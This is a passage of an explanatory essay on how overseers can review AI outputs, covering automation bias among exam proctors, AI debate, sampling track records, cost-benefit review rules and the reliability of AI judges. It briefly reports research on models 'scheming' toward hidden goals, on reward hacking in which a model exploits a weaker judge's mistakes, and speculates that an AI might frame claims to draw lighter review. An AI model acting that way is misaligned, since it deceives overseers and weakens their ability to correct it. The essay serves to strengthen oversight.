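A good reason to hide the AI's output is that people often accept it when it is wrong. *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment on the Duolingo English Test, an online exam that universities use in admissions. An AI system flags test takers whose typing suggests that they are copying a text, and human proctors review the recordings. Researchers attached fabricated alerts to old sessions with no cheating and mixed them in with the proctors' ordinary work. The proctors scored above 90% on their regular accuracy checks but upheld half of the fabricated alerts.

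This is automation bias, and the regular accuracy checks had not revealed it. Lee also cites a Wharton study in which people could consult an AI assistant on reasoning questions. When they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they followed that answer about 80% of the time.

The Duolingo team then changed the proctors' instructions but not the software. The team told proctors that an alert was only preliminary and that they had to find independent evidence in the video before upholding it. The rejection rate for fabricated alerts rose from 50% to 71%, but the two rates come from studies run one after the other, so other changes may explain part of the rise.

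Proctors also rejected more genuine alerts, 13% instead of 9%. Whether the change is worthwhile therefore depends on how many alerts are false. Among 1,000 alerts of which 100 are false, proctors using the new guidelines would clear 21 more innocent people and let 36 more cheats through. That trade might well be acceptable in an exam where someone could lose a university place, but it might not be in airport screening.

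An overseer can use both parts of this experiment by adding a few known false alerts to the reviewers' queue and asking reviewers to record the evidence they found.

### Claims that people judge badly

Independent evidence is scarce for hard-to-check claims. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, consider an extreme case. Some researchers propose having AI agents do much of the work of making more advanced AI safe. The agents' findings would feed into an estimate of how likely the next model is to be "scheming", which means covertly pursuing a hidden objective. The model either is or isn't scheming, but nobody can safely find out by releasing it and waiting to see what it does.

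Bowkis and colleagues call this a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task". A task is fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success, and hard to supervise if human judgement about it is systematically flawed. Whether a photograph contains a bus is also a fuzzy question, but people answer it easily. Fuzziness is different from taste because many fuzzy questions have a right answer.

Systematic flaws are worse than random ones because adding reviewers doesn't remove them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and polling more of them would not have exposed the error. Later experiments and theory corrected it. But if an overseer relies on a flawed safety estimate, the developer could release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

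The paper gives several reasons why an AI's mistakes may be harder to spot than a person's. The most important is that training on human approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, of which reviewers would catch 90. After more training it makes 20, of which reviewers would catch 10. The model is much better, but reviewers would now catch 50% of its errors instead of 90%.

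AI mistakes can also be unlike human ones. An agent might save a test for scheming as "scheming_test.py", which would reveal its purpose to the model taking the test. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not think to look for it. Agents that share weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes. They can also produce so much work that reviewers rush. Eventually, some of their arguments may rest on concepts that people can't understand.

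These are mostly predictions. The paper notes that people can still catch many current errors fairly easily, and it doesn't measure whether AI research contains more undetected mistakes than human research. The training argument is strong where human approval is the main reward, and weaker where automatic checks supply much of the reward. The argument also suggests that overseers should be cautious when they detect fewer errors, because the drop can mean better work, worse detection or both.

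### Checking parts of a claim

An overseer who can't check a whole claim may be able to check parts of it. Whether the flossing answer leads to more complications depends partly on how many patients rinse if nobody tells them not to, and how many patients given only a referral see a dentist. Surveys could measure both.

Bowkis and colleagues see two limits to this approach. Some parts will still need difficult judgements, such as whether a study of hospital patients applies to people who ask a chatbot, and the approach helps only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole.

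The other difficulty is putting the parts back together. Suppose ten studies each support a claim, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If their flaws are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is one in ten billion. If all ten rely on the same doubtful assumption, that chance could be as high as 10%. An overseer could check every study carefully, find nothing wrong and still be far too confident in the conclusion.

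People rarely have time to check every part of an assessment. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for choosing which parts a person should check when an AI has already scored them all. The rule favours parts where human judgements vary in ways that the AI's scores don't predict, and where that variation affects the final decision. A large gap between the AI's scores and people's isn't enough reason to check a part, because the gap may be easy to correct. If an AI always scores a paper's clarity two points too high, for example, the overseer can subtract two. But a score of seven for every paper is useless for telling them apart, even if seven is close to the human average.

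The researchers tested the rule on up to 3,408 papers submitted to a machine learning conference, using ten aspects of each paper, such as originality and rigour. Human judgements on three aspects, combined with the AI's scores, predicted the reviewers' overall scores about as well as human judgements on all ten. However, the researchers used a language model to extract the human judgements from existing reviews, which probably makes the predictions look better than they would be in practice. Because the rule predicts what reviewers think, it also can't correct a bias they share.

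### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers, and a judge, who can be a person or a weaker model, picks one. The hope is that false claims are harder to defend than true ones when an opponent is looking for flaws, so the judge only has to follow the argument instead of doing the whole task.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate between AIs helps people identify true statements, using five experiments with 507 people in total. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological topic, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the answers, accuracy did not improve.

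The gain is real, but the final figure is low, since a coin toss would get 50%. A weighted vote among several judges did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

Judges may also respond to style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged AI debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit a known bias, for example by making them longer or adding jargon or logical fallacies. These changes moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent suspect.

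The researchers kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary jargon may have less effect. But training a model to win debates would select for persuasive tricks in much the same way.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined when debate works, using programming and logic puzzles with known solutions. One copy of a model proposed an answer, another acted as a critic that could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them.

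Where debate helped, judges endorsed wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, so an overseer can usually skip further rounds. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but an overseer can test both conditions on solved problems before relying on a critic.

Debate can also help a judge stay accurate during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker AI judge's approval as the reward. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell, because the model was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The model's peak accuracy was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3%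 when the reward came from the correct answers themselves, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

This depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, the critic won on almost every problem by writing longer and longer objections, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but also kept the critic from explaining complicated flaws clearly.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that debate will be enough for the hardest claims. Debate works only if the judge can assess the disputed step correctly, and existing versions have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that share a weakness. Debate so far seems better suited to claims that would be overturned by a single identifiable mistake, such as a faulty line of code, than to claims that rest on a broad body of evidence.

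### Similar questions with known answers

An overseer can also test the AI on similar questions with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using questions that an expert can settle but the overseer's reviewers can't, or research whose results came after the model's training data ended. For the dental claim, the overseer could show the AI the methods of recent trials on care after extractions and ask it to predict their results. If it gets 45 of 50 right, its estimate about flossing deserves more weight than an untested opinion.

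This test is weaker if solved questions are easier than unsolved ones, which they may be. Researchers tend to run trials where the outcome is easy to measure, and a model can do well on those and badly elsewhere. The overseer can't measure how well the results carry over to unsolved questions, because that would require checking claims that nobody can check. Including questions whose answers surprised experts helps, because a model that has only learned to repeat accepted opinion will do well on the unsurprising ones.

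### When a check is worth its cost

All these methods cost something, and none catches every error. An overseer should review a claim when the expected saving exceeds the cost:

$$p \times c \times L > k$$

Here $p$ is the chance the claim is wrong, $c$ is the chance the review catches the error, $L$ is the loss if the error gets through, and $k$ is the cost of the review. The example uses an invented batch of AI judgments that includes 700 checkable facts and 100 hard-to-check claims. The last column shows the same 100 claims when an error does less harm.

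| | Checkable facts | Hard-to-check claims | Hard-to-check claims, smaller loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of claims | 700 | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of error | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Chance of catching an error | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Loss from an error | $50 | $1,000 | $200 |
| Expected saving per review | $1.90 | $90 | $18 |
| Cost per review | $0.05 | $40 | $40 |
| Decision | Check all | Review all | Sample |

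Checking all 700 facts costs 35 dollars and saves about 1,330 dollars. Reviewing the 100 hard-to-check claims costs 4,000 dollars and saves about 9,000 dollars if each error costs 1,000 dollars, though the review still misses six of the 15 expected errors. If each error costs less than about 444 dollars, reviewing all 100 claims costs more than it saves, and the overseer should review only a sample.

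The chance of catching an error is easy to overestimate. If reviewers tend to go along with the AI, as the Duolingo proctors did, that chance might be 0.25 instead of 0.6. The expected saving on each of the costlier claims would then fall from 90 dollars to 37.50, and full review would cost more than it saves. In that case the overseer should first try to improve the review, for example by requiring independent evidence.

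The rule also leaves out the harm reviewers do when they overturn correct claims. If they wrongly change 5% of the 85 correct claims, and each mistake costs 1,000 dollars, the loss is about 4,250 dollars, which offsets most of the review's 5,000-dollar gain. An overseer can reduce this harm by telling reviewers to apply the courts' clear-error standard.

Average error rates can hide claims that deserve more attention. Suppose each error costs 200 dollars and a second model disagrees with the AI on 20 of the 100 claims. If 9 of those 20 are wrong, reviewing each one saves 54 dollars on average, which is more than the 40 dollars a review costs. The other 80 claims contain 6 errors, so reviewing one saves only 9 dollars on average. The overseer should review the 20 disputed claims and a random sample of the rest.

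### How a track record earns deference

Checking a sample of an AI's claims corrects only the errors in that sample. Its main use is to estimate how often the AI is wrong, which requires the overseer to choose claims at random. Reviewing only the suspicious ones would make the AI look worse than it is and would miss its confident mistakes.

Checking a fairly small sample of answers can show roughly how accurate a model is. In a simulation by Choi and colleagues, GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of 8,000 questions correctly, and estimates from samples of 200 answers were typically within about 2.5 percentage points of that figure. The researchers grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence, then sampled each group in proportion to its size. This works even if the stated confidence is badly wrong, because it is used only to form the groups. Grouping helps only a little, since an ordinary random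 sample of 200 answers would have a typical error of about 2.8 points.

To earn deference, an AI needs a low error rate that the overseer has measured. Suppose reviewers check 300 random claims and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean sample would be

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$$

so the overseer can be about 95% confident that the rate is below roughly 1%. For other sample sizes, dividing three by the number of clean claims gives a close approximation to the limit. A hundred clean claims support only a limit of about 3%.

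For hard-to-check claims, "no errors" means none that the reviewers could find. If they catch 60% of errors, 300 clean reviews put the upper limit on the AI's error rate at about 1.7%. Even at that rate, reviewing a claim on which an error costs 1,000 dollars saves only about 10 dollars on average, so the overseer can defer to the AI on most claims instead of reviewing every one. But clean reviews can't reveal a kind of error that reviewers never notice. This is why Bowkis and colleagues' argument limits how much deference a record can justify, and why the overseer should also test the AI on questions with known answers.

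Correlated errors also weaken a record. If the 300 claims come from only 30 patient files, and the AI tends to get a whole file right or wrong, the sample is closer to 30 independent checks than to 300. The limit rises to nearly 10%.

A random sample of separate claims avoids that problem for the current batch, but the next batch may be different. Suppose the AI always misreads one type of insurance policy, which accounts for 0.5% of claims. A sample of 300 has a 22% chance of including none of these claims. If many new customers then sign up for that type of policy and it grows to 20% of claims, the error rate rises to 20%.

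The overseer therefore has to keep sampling even after the AI has proved reliable enough to defer to. Reviewing a random 10 of every 100 claims takes about a tenth of the time needed to review them all. If the error rate jumped to 15%, reviewers who catch 60% of errors would have about a 61% chance of finding at least one error in the first sample of 10, and about an 85% chance by the end of the second.

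The record also has to show what the AI got wrong. In an example from Lee, an AI system reports that a test taker is wearing something that looks like headphones, and the proctor sees that it is a hearing aid. If the proctor can record only whether to flag the session, they answer no, and the system logs a detection error even though there wasn't one. The form should have separate questions for whether the AI described the object correctly and whether the rules forbid the object.

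A new model has no track record, even if it keeps the old one's name. Dubois and colleagues note that a different model may respond differently to the same instructions. An update that fixes many old errors can introduce a few new ones, and reviewers who have spent months learning where the old model went wrong may look for the new errors in the wrong places.

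## Reviewing judgments of taste

No test can settle whether the referral's extra caution is worth the detail it leaves out, which is the last part of the dental verdict. An overseer can still check whether the AI made that judgment properly and whether the result falls within the acceptable range. Both checks depend on whose standards the AI should apply.

### Whose taste counts

Users have the strongest claim to decide a question when it mainly affects them, because they know their own circumstances and live with the result. Someone with a sore jaw, for example, can reasonably choose between blunt and gentle advice. But users may reward flattery, and they have no special right to make choices that affect other people.

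People who never use an AI have a claim to be heard when its choices affect them, as when it ranks their applications for benefits. A representative panel can speak for them, although its majority may outvote the people with the most at stake.

Experts can foresee consequences that other people miss. A dentist knows what tends to happen to patients who get vague advice, and that knowledge should inform the choice without determining it.

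A developer has a claim to decide matters of taste because it is responsible for its product and can apply one standard consistently. That claim is strongest on matters such as tone, where users who dislike the result can switch to another product. This argument assumes that other products differ, but Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) found in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* that they differ less than people do.

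Researchers gave 1,649 American adults and 23 AI models the same ten dilemmas, each of which set two values against each other. In one, a user with little savings has had a bad day at work and wants a resignation letter. The AI can write it at once, which respects the user's autonomy, or first go through the user's finances, which the researchers count as helpfulness. Safety came first for 33% of people, honesty for 23%, autonomy for 19%, helpfulness for 18% and equity for 8%. None of the models put autonomy or helpfulness first, so no model shared the top priority of 37% of people. The researchers tested the models with their default settings, and users may get different behaviour if they know how to ask for it.

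Developers also influence the outcome when they appear to leave it to others. Buyl and colleagues note that Anthropic largely let its crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. OpenAI chose its labellers partly because they agreed with its researchers.

A reasonable default is to let users decide matters that mainly affect them, within limits that the public sets through law or a representative panel. Experts would estimate the risks, and the developer would decide the rest, such as house style. The overseer should record who decides what before reviewing any verdicts, because otherwise reviewers will tend to apply their own taste.

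### What written principles leave open

Whoever has the right to decide can write down principles for the AI to follow, but the principles won't settle every case. Buyl and colleagues measure how much they leave open. For each pair of answers, they ask which answer each principle favours, if either. There are three possible results:

- *Consensus*: at least one principle favours an answer, and none favours the other.
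- *Conflict*: some principles favour one answer and some favour the other.
- *Indifference*: no principle favours either answer.

The dental pair is a case of conflict if the principles are "refer people to experts" and "give practical help". An annotator, human or AI, must then decide which principle matters more. Cases of consensus don't require that decision, so Buyl and colleagues define *arbitrariness* as the share of consensus cases in which an annotator with a preference picks the answer that the principles oppose.

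A principle's *priority* is a weight that they estimate from the conflicts. The probability that an annotator sides with principle $c$ over principle $c'$ is modelled as

$$\Pr(c \text{ wins over } c') = \sigma(w_c - w_{c'})$$

where $\sigma$ is the same function that reward models use. If annotators side with "refer people to experts" in 75% of its conflicts with "give practical help", the gap between the two weights is $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$.

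The researchers applied 21 principles to two public collections of human choices about chatbot safety, one from Anthropic and the other called PKU-SafeRLHF. The principles conflicted in only 15–20% of pairs. Arbitrariness among the human annotators was 28.9% in Anthropic's collection and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Annotators in Anthropic's collection gave high priority to rejecting conspiracy theories and cruelty, and low priority to helpfulness and free speech, which is unsurprising because this part of the collection was about avoiding harm.

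The 28.9% figure is hard to interpret because GPT-4o acted as the "oracle" that decided which answer each principle favoured. GPT-4o's own arbitrariness on the same data was under 1% because it was compared with its own readings. If people applied every principle perfectly but the oracle named the wrong answer in 20% of consensus cases, they would appear arbitrary 20% of the time. The principles also came from a separate project, so nobody had asked these annotators to follow them.

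*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) suggests that some of what Buyl and colleagues call arbitrariness is better described as misreading or ignoring a principle's text. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) adds that a single choice can rest on several unrelated or even conflicting reasons, so it helps to ask annotators why they chose as they did.

The models in that study, which also included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, are now old, but newer work suggests the oracle problem remains. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) had six models, including GPT-5.4-mini, apply the same principles to the same pairs. When two models both judged that a principle applied, they agreed on which answer it favoured 73% of the time, compared with about 81% for repeated readings by one model. A different oracle would probably have given Buyl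 and colleagues different figures.

Clifford and colleagues also compared two ways of turning the principles into a verdict, showing an AI judge the whole list and taking a majority vote of the principles. The two methods agreed 73% of the time. Filtering out weak principles and rewriting vague ones raised this to 78%. Better drafting therefore helps, but it still leaves much of the decision to whoever applies the list.

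An overseer can make a measure of arbitrariness more meaningful by having several models and a few people read each principle, and counting only the cases where they agree. A choice that goes against their consensus is worth reviewing more closely.

### A checklist for reviewing a choice

The errors listed in the Australian case *House v The King* offer a way to carry out that closer look. A bankrupt man had pawned goods that he had bought on credit and not paid for, and a judge sentenced him to three months' hard labour. Applying its list, the High Court of Australia left the sentence alone. Each error has a counterpart for AI:

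| Ground in *House* | Question for the overseer | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong principle | Did the AI apply the standard in its instructions? | Compare its reasons with the instructions |
| Irrelevant matter | Did something affect the choice that shouldn't have? | Swap the order of the answers or change their layout, and run the AI again |
| Mistaken fact | Does the choice depend on a false claim? | Check the claim like any other matter of fact |
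| Omitted consideration | Did the AI ignore something the standard tells it to weigh? | Add a reminder and run the AI again |
| Result outside the range | Would the people whose taste counts accept the result? | Ask a panel of them |

The last ground also lets an Australian appeal court infer from a plainly unjust result that something went wrong, even if the court can't identify the mistake. This is useful for reviewing AI, whose stated reasons may have little to do with its output.

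An example from *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) shows how the checklist works. A parent writes in Malayalam, a language of southern India, that their nine-year-old daughter has cut her forehead in a fall, and asks which department should stitch the cut to avoid a large scar.

Suppose a health charity's chatbot produces two answers to a family's question about a child's cut. Answer A recommends a plastic surgeon. Answer B explains that an emergency doctor or general surgeon can close many such cuts well if the child arrives promptly. The charity has told its AI judge to prefer the answer that would help the family more, given what they can reach and afford. The judge picks A on the grounds that it is "more expert" and that only a plastic surgeon can prevent a large scar.

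The overseer goes through the five grounds:

- *Wrong principle.* The judge rewarded expertise, but the instructions asked for usefulness to this family.
- *Irrelevant matter.* The judge still picks A after the overseer swaps the order and evens out the length, so there is no sign of this error.
- *Mistaken fact.* Other doctors can treat many of these cuts effectively, as Mukherjee and colleagues point out, so the judge's claim about plastic surgeons is false.
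- *Omitted consideration.* The judge's reasons don't mention cost or travel.
- *Result outside the range.* On a panel of 20 local parents and health workers, 17 would accept B and 6 would accept A, with some accepting both. The charity allows any answer that at least a quarter of the panel accepts, so A is just inside the range.

The other errors are a good reason to reconsider the choice of A, even though an overseer who looked only at the result would accept it. The overseer corrects the false claim, adds a reminder about cost and travel, and runs the judge 20 more times. If the judge now picks B 19 times, the errors affected its choice, and the overseer should look for the same errors in other verdicts. If it still picks A, the overseer should accept that choice, even if they would have picked B.

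Appeal courts can send a case back to a trial judge, but they can't test the judge by having them decide it 20 times with one consideration added.

### Setting the acceptable range

The charity's panel marked every answer it would accept, which is the response-set method from the study by Guerdan and colleagues. The charity then needed a cutoff:

$$\text{answer } y \text{ is acceptable if } \frac{\text{panel members who accept } y}{\text{panel members}} \ge \tau$$

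Both answers about the forehead are acceptable with a cutoff of $\tau = 0.25$, but only B is with $\tau = 0.5$. Guerdan and colleagues call the cutoff a policy determination, so the people who decide whose taste counts should also approve it. A low cutoff makes sense for tone or layout, where an unpopular choice does little harm, and a higher one when a poor choice could leave a family with a bill it can't pay.

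Small panels measure these shares imprecisely. If 6 of 20 people accept an answer, the share in the wider population could plausibly be from 15% to 52%. The overseer can recruit a larger panel for important questions, or pool the results for many similar ones. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 ratings per item for *Artificial Hivemind*, their study of open-ended questions, and note that existing collections typically have only a few per item, such as three.

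A single cutoff for everyone can also exclude a minority. Suppose 10 of 100 panel members read the chatbot's answers in a second language and accept only short, plain ones, while the other 90 accept only detailed ones. A cutoff of 25% would rule out every answer the ten accept. The overseer should calculate the shares separately for groups with different needs, and consider giving those groups different answers.

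### Whether AI judges can replace the panel

Human panels are expensive, so developers often use several AI judges instead and treat their agreement as a sign that the scores are sound. Mukherjee and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested this assumption on 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people and five AI judges, including GPT-4, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4, scored each answer on three rubrics.

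The table gives average correlations between pairs of scorers, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one:

| Rubric | Two AI judges | An AI judge and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 |

Mukherjee and colleagues class the first two rubrics as subjective. On these, AI judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% and 66% as high as people's agreement with one another. On task quality, which has verifiable requirements, it was 88% as high. An overseer who saw only the agreement between AI judges would not have seen this difference.

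Whether an answer contains an invented claim is a matter of fact, so "subjective" is a questionable label for hallucinations. The low agreement on hallucinations may partly reflect claims that were hard to check. Linguistic acceptability, which had the largest gap, is closer to a matter of taste.

Comparing an AI judge with the average of several people's scores can also make it look better than it is. On task quality, an AI judge's correlation with the average of all three people was 0.519, higher than the 0.474 between two people. But an average is less noisy than one person's scores, so it is easier to correlate with. When compared with one person at a time, the AI judges correlated less well than people did with each other. An overseer can avoid this mistake by holding one person out, then comparing that person and the AI judge with the same remaining people.

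The researchers found a weaker match on a second set of health questions, with 14 AI judges. The average correlation was 0.180 between AI judges and 0.093 between an AI judge and the human ratings. The records did not identify individual raters, so there is no comparable figure for the correlation between human raters.

### Why adding judges did not help much

Averaging several judges cancels only the errors that they don't share, and a standard formula shows how much that helps. If each AI judge has correlation $r_{JH}$ with a person, and each pair of AI judges has correlation $r_{JJ}$, the average of $k$ equally good judges has this correlation with a person:

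$$r_k = r_{JH}\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,r_{JJ}}}$$

As $k$ grows, this approaches $r_{JH}/\sqrt{r_{JJ}}$. For linguistic acceptability the limit is about 0.35, slightly below the 0.357 from one more person. An average of very many people would reach about 0.60. Adding AI judges therefore brings the overseer closer to the judgments AI judges share, which on this rubric differ from those people share.

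The study's results fit this explanation. On task quality, the average of two AI judges was enough to match a single held-out person. On the other two rubrics, the average of all five still fell short, and Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that no number of these judges would be enough. That may be too strong for hallucinations, where the formula suggests that eight or more equally good judges could narrowly overtake one person. They would still be far behind a large human panel.

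### Measuring human disagreement first

An overseer can look for this problem before running any AI judge by using $d_R$, a number that Mukherjee and colleagues calculate from the human scores alone. With three raters, $d_R$ is 1 if their scores rise and fall together perfectly and 3 if their scores are unrelated. It was about 2.1 for task quality and 2.4 for the two subjective rubrics. Across nine combinations of rubric and subject, AI judges tended to match people less well when $d_R$ was higher.

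This measure separates the two kinds of rubric but doesn't rank the cases within them. Among the six subjective combinations, it had no relationship with how well the AI judges did. It also adds little to a simpler statistic. If three raters use the scale equally widely and each pair has correlation $r$, then

$$d_R = \frac{3}{1+2r^2}$$

The human correlations of 0.474 and 0.357 give 2.07 and 2.39, close to the reported values. The researchers found that ordinary agreement between raters predicted the problem about as well. An overseer can therefore have three people score a sample and calculate how well they agree. Low agreement is a reason to test AI judges against people before relying on them. The study had only one verifiable rubric, so it can't establish a precise threshold.

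Other studies also find that how closely AI judges match people depends on the criterion. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), the correlation between AI judges' and people's average ratings was 0.60 for how guarded a model's answers were, but 0.14 for how deferential they were. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports correlations of only 0.23 to 0.39 between different people's scores on creative tasks such as inventing acronyms. When people disagree this much, an AI judge can hardly be expected to match them closely.

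AI panels can work well on more checkable criteria. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation in many languages, found a correlation of 0.78 between the average of three AI judges and the average of three people. Individual people had a correlation of about 0.71 with one another, but that figure again isn't directly comparable because it doesn't use averages. Two separate panels of three people would be expected to reach about 0.88, so the AI panel was a good but imperfect substitute.

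### AI judges of legal reasoning

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges on a task that mixes rules with evaluation. GPT-5.4 analysed recent free-speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three AI judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) then compared its analyses with the court's and scored how comprehensive they were.

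The AI judges agreed with one another more than the students did (0.41 versus 0.09, corrected for chance). But each AI judge's scores correlated with the students' average score at only 0.16 to 0.33. The researchers conclude that the AI judges were consistent but not a valid substitute for people.

The students agreed more than the agreement statistic of 0.09 implies. They gave mostly fours and fives out of five, and 87% of their scores were within one point of each other. The statistic is low because it corrects for chance agreement, which is high when nearly all scores are high. With human scores this noisy and in such a narrow range, even a perfect judge might reach a correlation of only about 0.5 with the average of three students. The AI judges agreed with the students about which of three sets of instructions produced the best analyses, so they seem useful for comparing systems, but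 less so for scoring one analysis.

One of the cases concerned photocopies and printouts that people had sent to a prisoner in Turkey. The court accepted that prison staff couldn't reasonably check large numbers of them for hidden messages. GPT-5.4's analyses missed this practical point, which is an omitted consideration in the sense of *House* and the kind of point an expert can add.

### Fitting a judge to people's choices

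If an AI judge fails the comparison with people, the overseer can try to adjust it. Cao and colleagues reweighted judges' attribute comparisons, which improved agreement with reference labels for all 21 judges. This method needs relatively few labels. In three datasets they examined closely, most of the gain came from the first 128 to 256. With 256 labels per dataset, reweighting beat further training of the model on all four judges they compared, but with all the available labels, further training did better on three of the four.

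Reweighting can't add a consideration that the judge never assessed. If nobody asks the judge which answer is more affordable, no set of weights will account for the family's budget. Mukherjee and colleagues found a similar limit when they looked for the best way to combine their five judges' scores. Even the best combination left about 80% of the variation in people's average scores unexplained on the two subjective rubrics, and 55% on task quality.

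They also trained three smaller models on human ratings of health answers. The models began to use more of the scale, but their scores moved only slightly closer to people's. Showing a model some human-rated examples alongside each new answer worked better. One model reached a correlation of 0.184 with people this way, compared with an average of 0.081 for the three untrained models, but that is still far too low for it to replace a panel.

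### Giving different people different answers

A single set of weights imposes one trade-off on everyone. An alternative is to let users choose, or to learn each user's priorities from their past choices. Personalisation suits matters that are the user's to decide, such as how much detail to include. It shouldn't change the facts in an answer or let one user decide how much risk other people bear.

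Mitic and colleagues argue that a small menu of models would help a lot. In their calculations, the average shortfall from each person's ideal was 47% smaller with two hypothetical models, one with honesty as its only value and one with autonomy, than with all 23 real models together.

That result depends on how they measure the match between a person and a model. They multiply the weight the person gives each value by the weight the model gives it, then add up the products. Take someone who gives autonomy a weight of 0.4, safety and honesty 0.2 each, and helpfulness and equity 0.1 each. A model with the same weights scores 0.26. A model that gives all its weight to autonomy scores 0.4, although few people would want an assistant that ignored safety and honesty.

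Mitic and colleagues acknowledge that the 47% figure is specific to this measure. Their evidence that models neglect some people's priorities is stronger than their case for this remedy. A more realistic menu might offer a few balanced profiles, each with a different emphasis.

### When acceptable choices are all alike

Reviewers who check choices one at a time can miss a pattern across them. Suppose a panel prefers the shorter of two good answers in 60% of cases, but an AI judge picks the shorter one in 98%. Each choice may be acceptable, but a chatbot trained on them would give almost everyone short answers.

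Jiang and colleagues found signs that this kind of narrowing is already common. They had 25 models respond 50 times to each open-ended request. When they asked for a metaphor about time, most responses compared it to a river. For 79% of model-request pairs, the average similarity between the model's responses was above 0.8, while responses to unrelated requests usually scored between 0.1 and 0.2. AI judges and reward models also tracked people's ratings less well when people disagreed or thought the answers were about equally good. Training on these models' scores can favour one answer when people would be happy with several.

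Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, because any two metaphors about time share a topic and a format. When they compared responses that expressed different ideas but answered the same request, 20–32% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded that level two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. Neither study includes matched human responses, so we don't know how much more varied people's responses would be.

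Schaeffer and colleagues also found that a river appeared in 80.5% of the metaphors for time from 15 newer models, so they don't dispute that one idea dominates. But time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and changing the instructions reliably made responses more diverse. An overseer may therefore be able to restore some variety without retraining the model.

Models from different developers may also be growing more alike. Mitic and colleagues found that the weight given to autonomy fell across successive versions in five of six model families. In low-stakes dilemmas, the oldest DeepSeek model they tested chose autonomy in 18 of 27 cases, and the newest in 1 of 35.

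To catch this, the overseer should compare the overall pattern of an AI judge's choices with the panel's. If the judge's choices are much more one-sided than the panel's, the overseer can take the pairs that the panel finds equally good and either count them as ties or leave them out of training.

### How many choices to review

The cost rule for factual claims also works for judgments of taste if we redefine $p$, the chance of error, as the chance that the AI reached its choice improperly or chose something outside the acceptable range.

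Suppose the invented batch of judgments from the earlier example also contains 200 preference judgments. The chance of error is 3%, a panel would catch 80% of the errors, and each error costs 100 dollars. The expected saving per review, in dollars, is

$$0.03 \times 0.8 \times 100 = 2.40$$

A panel costs $25 per judgment, so the overseer should send it only a sample. Sending all 200 would cost $5,000 and save about $480. Full review would be worthwhile only if more than 31% of the choices were improper.

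Cheap tests can show which judgments the panel should review. Suppose the overseer runs every judgment again with the answers in the opposite order, and the AI's choice changes on 10 of them. If 4 of those 10 are improper, sending each to the panel saves 32 dollars on average, which is more than the review costs. The other 190 contain about two improper choices, so reviewing one saves only about 84 cents on average. The overseer should send all 10 to the panel, along with a small random sample of the rest to look for problems the test can't reveal.

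## What goes wrong when a question is misclassified

Every kind of review described so far depends on the overseer classifying the question correctly. *Misclassification* means treating a matter of fact as a matter of taste, or the reverse. If someone told the dental chatbot they planned to rinse hard an hour after an extraction, and it replied that aftercare is a personal choice, it would be treating a medical fact as a matter of taste. A developer who marks every informal reply as an error makes the opposite mistake, because no fact about dentistry makes a formal tone correct. An AI might also learn to present its claims as matters of fact or of taste depending on which gets the lighter review.

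### Facts treated as matters of taste

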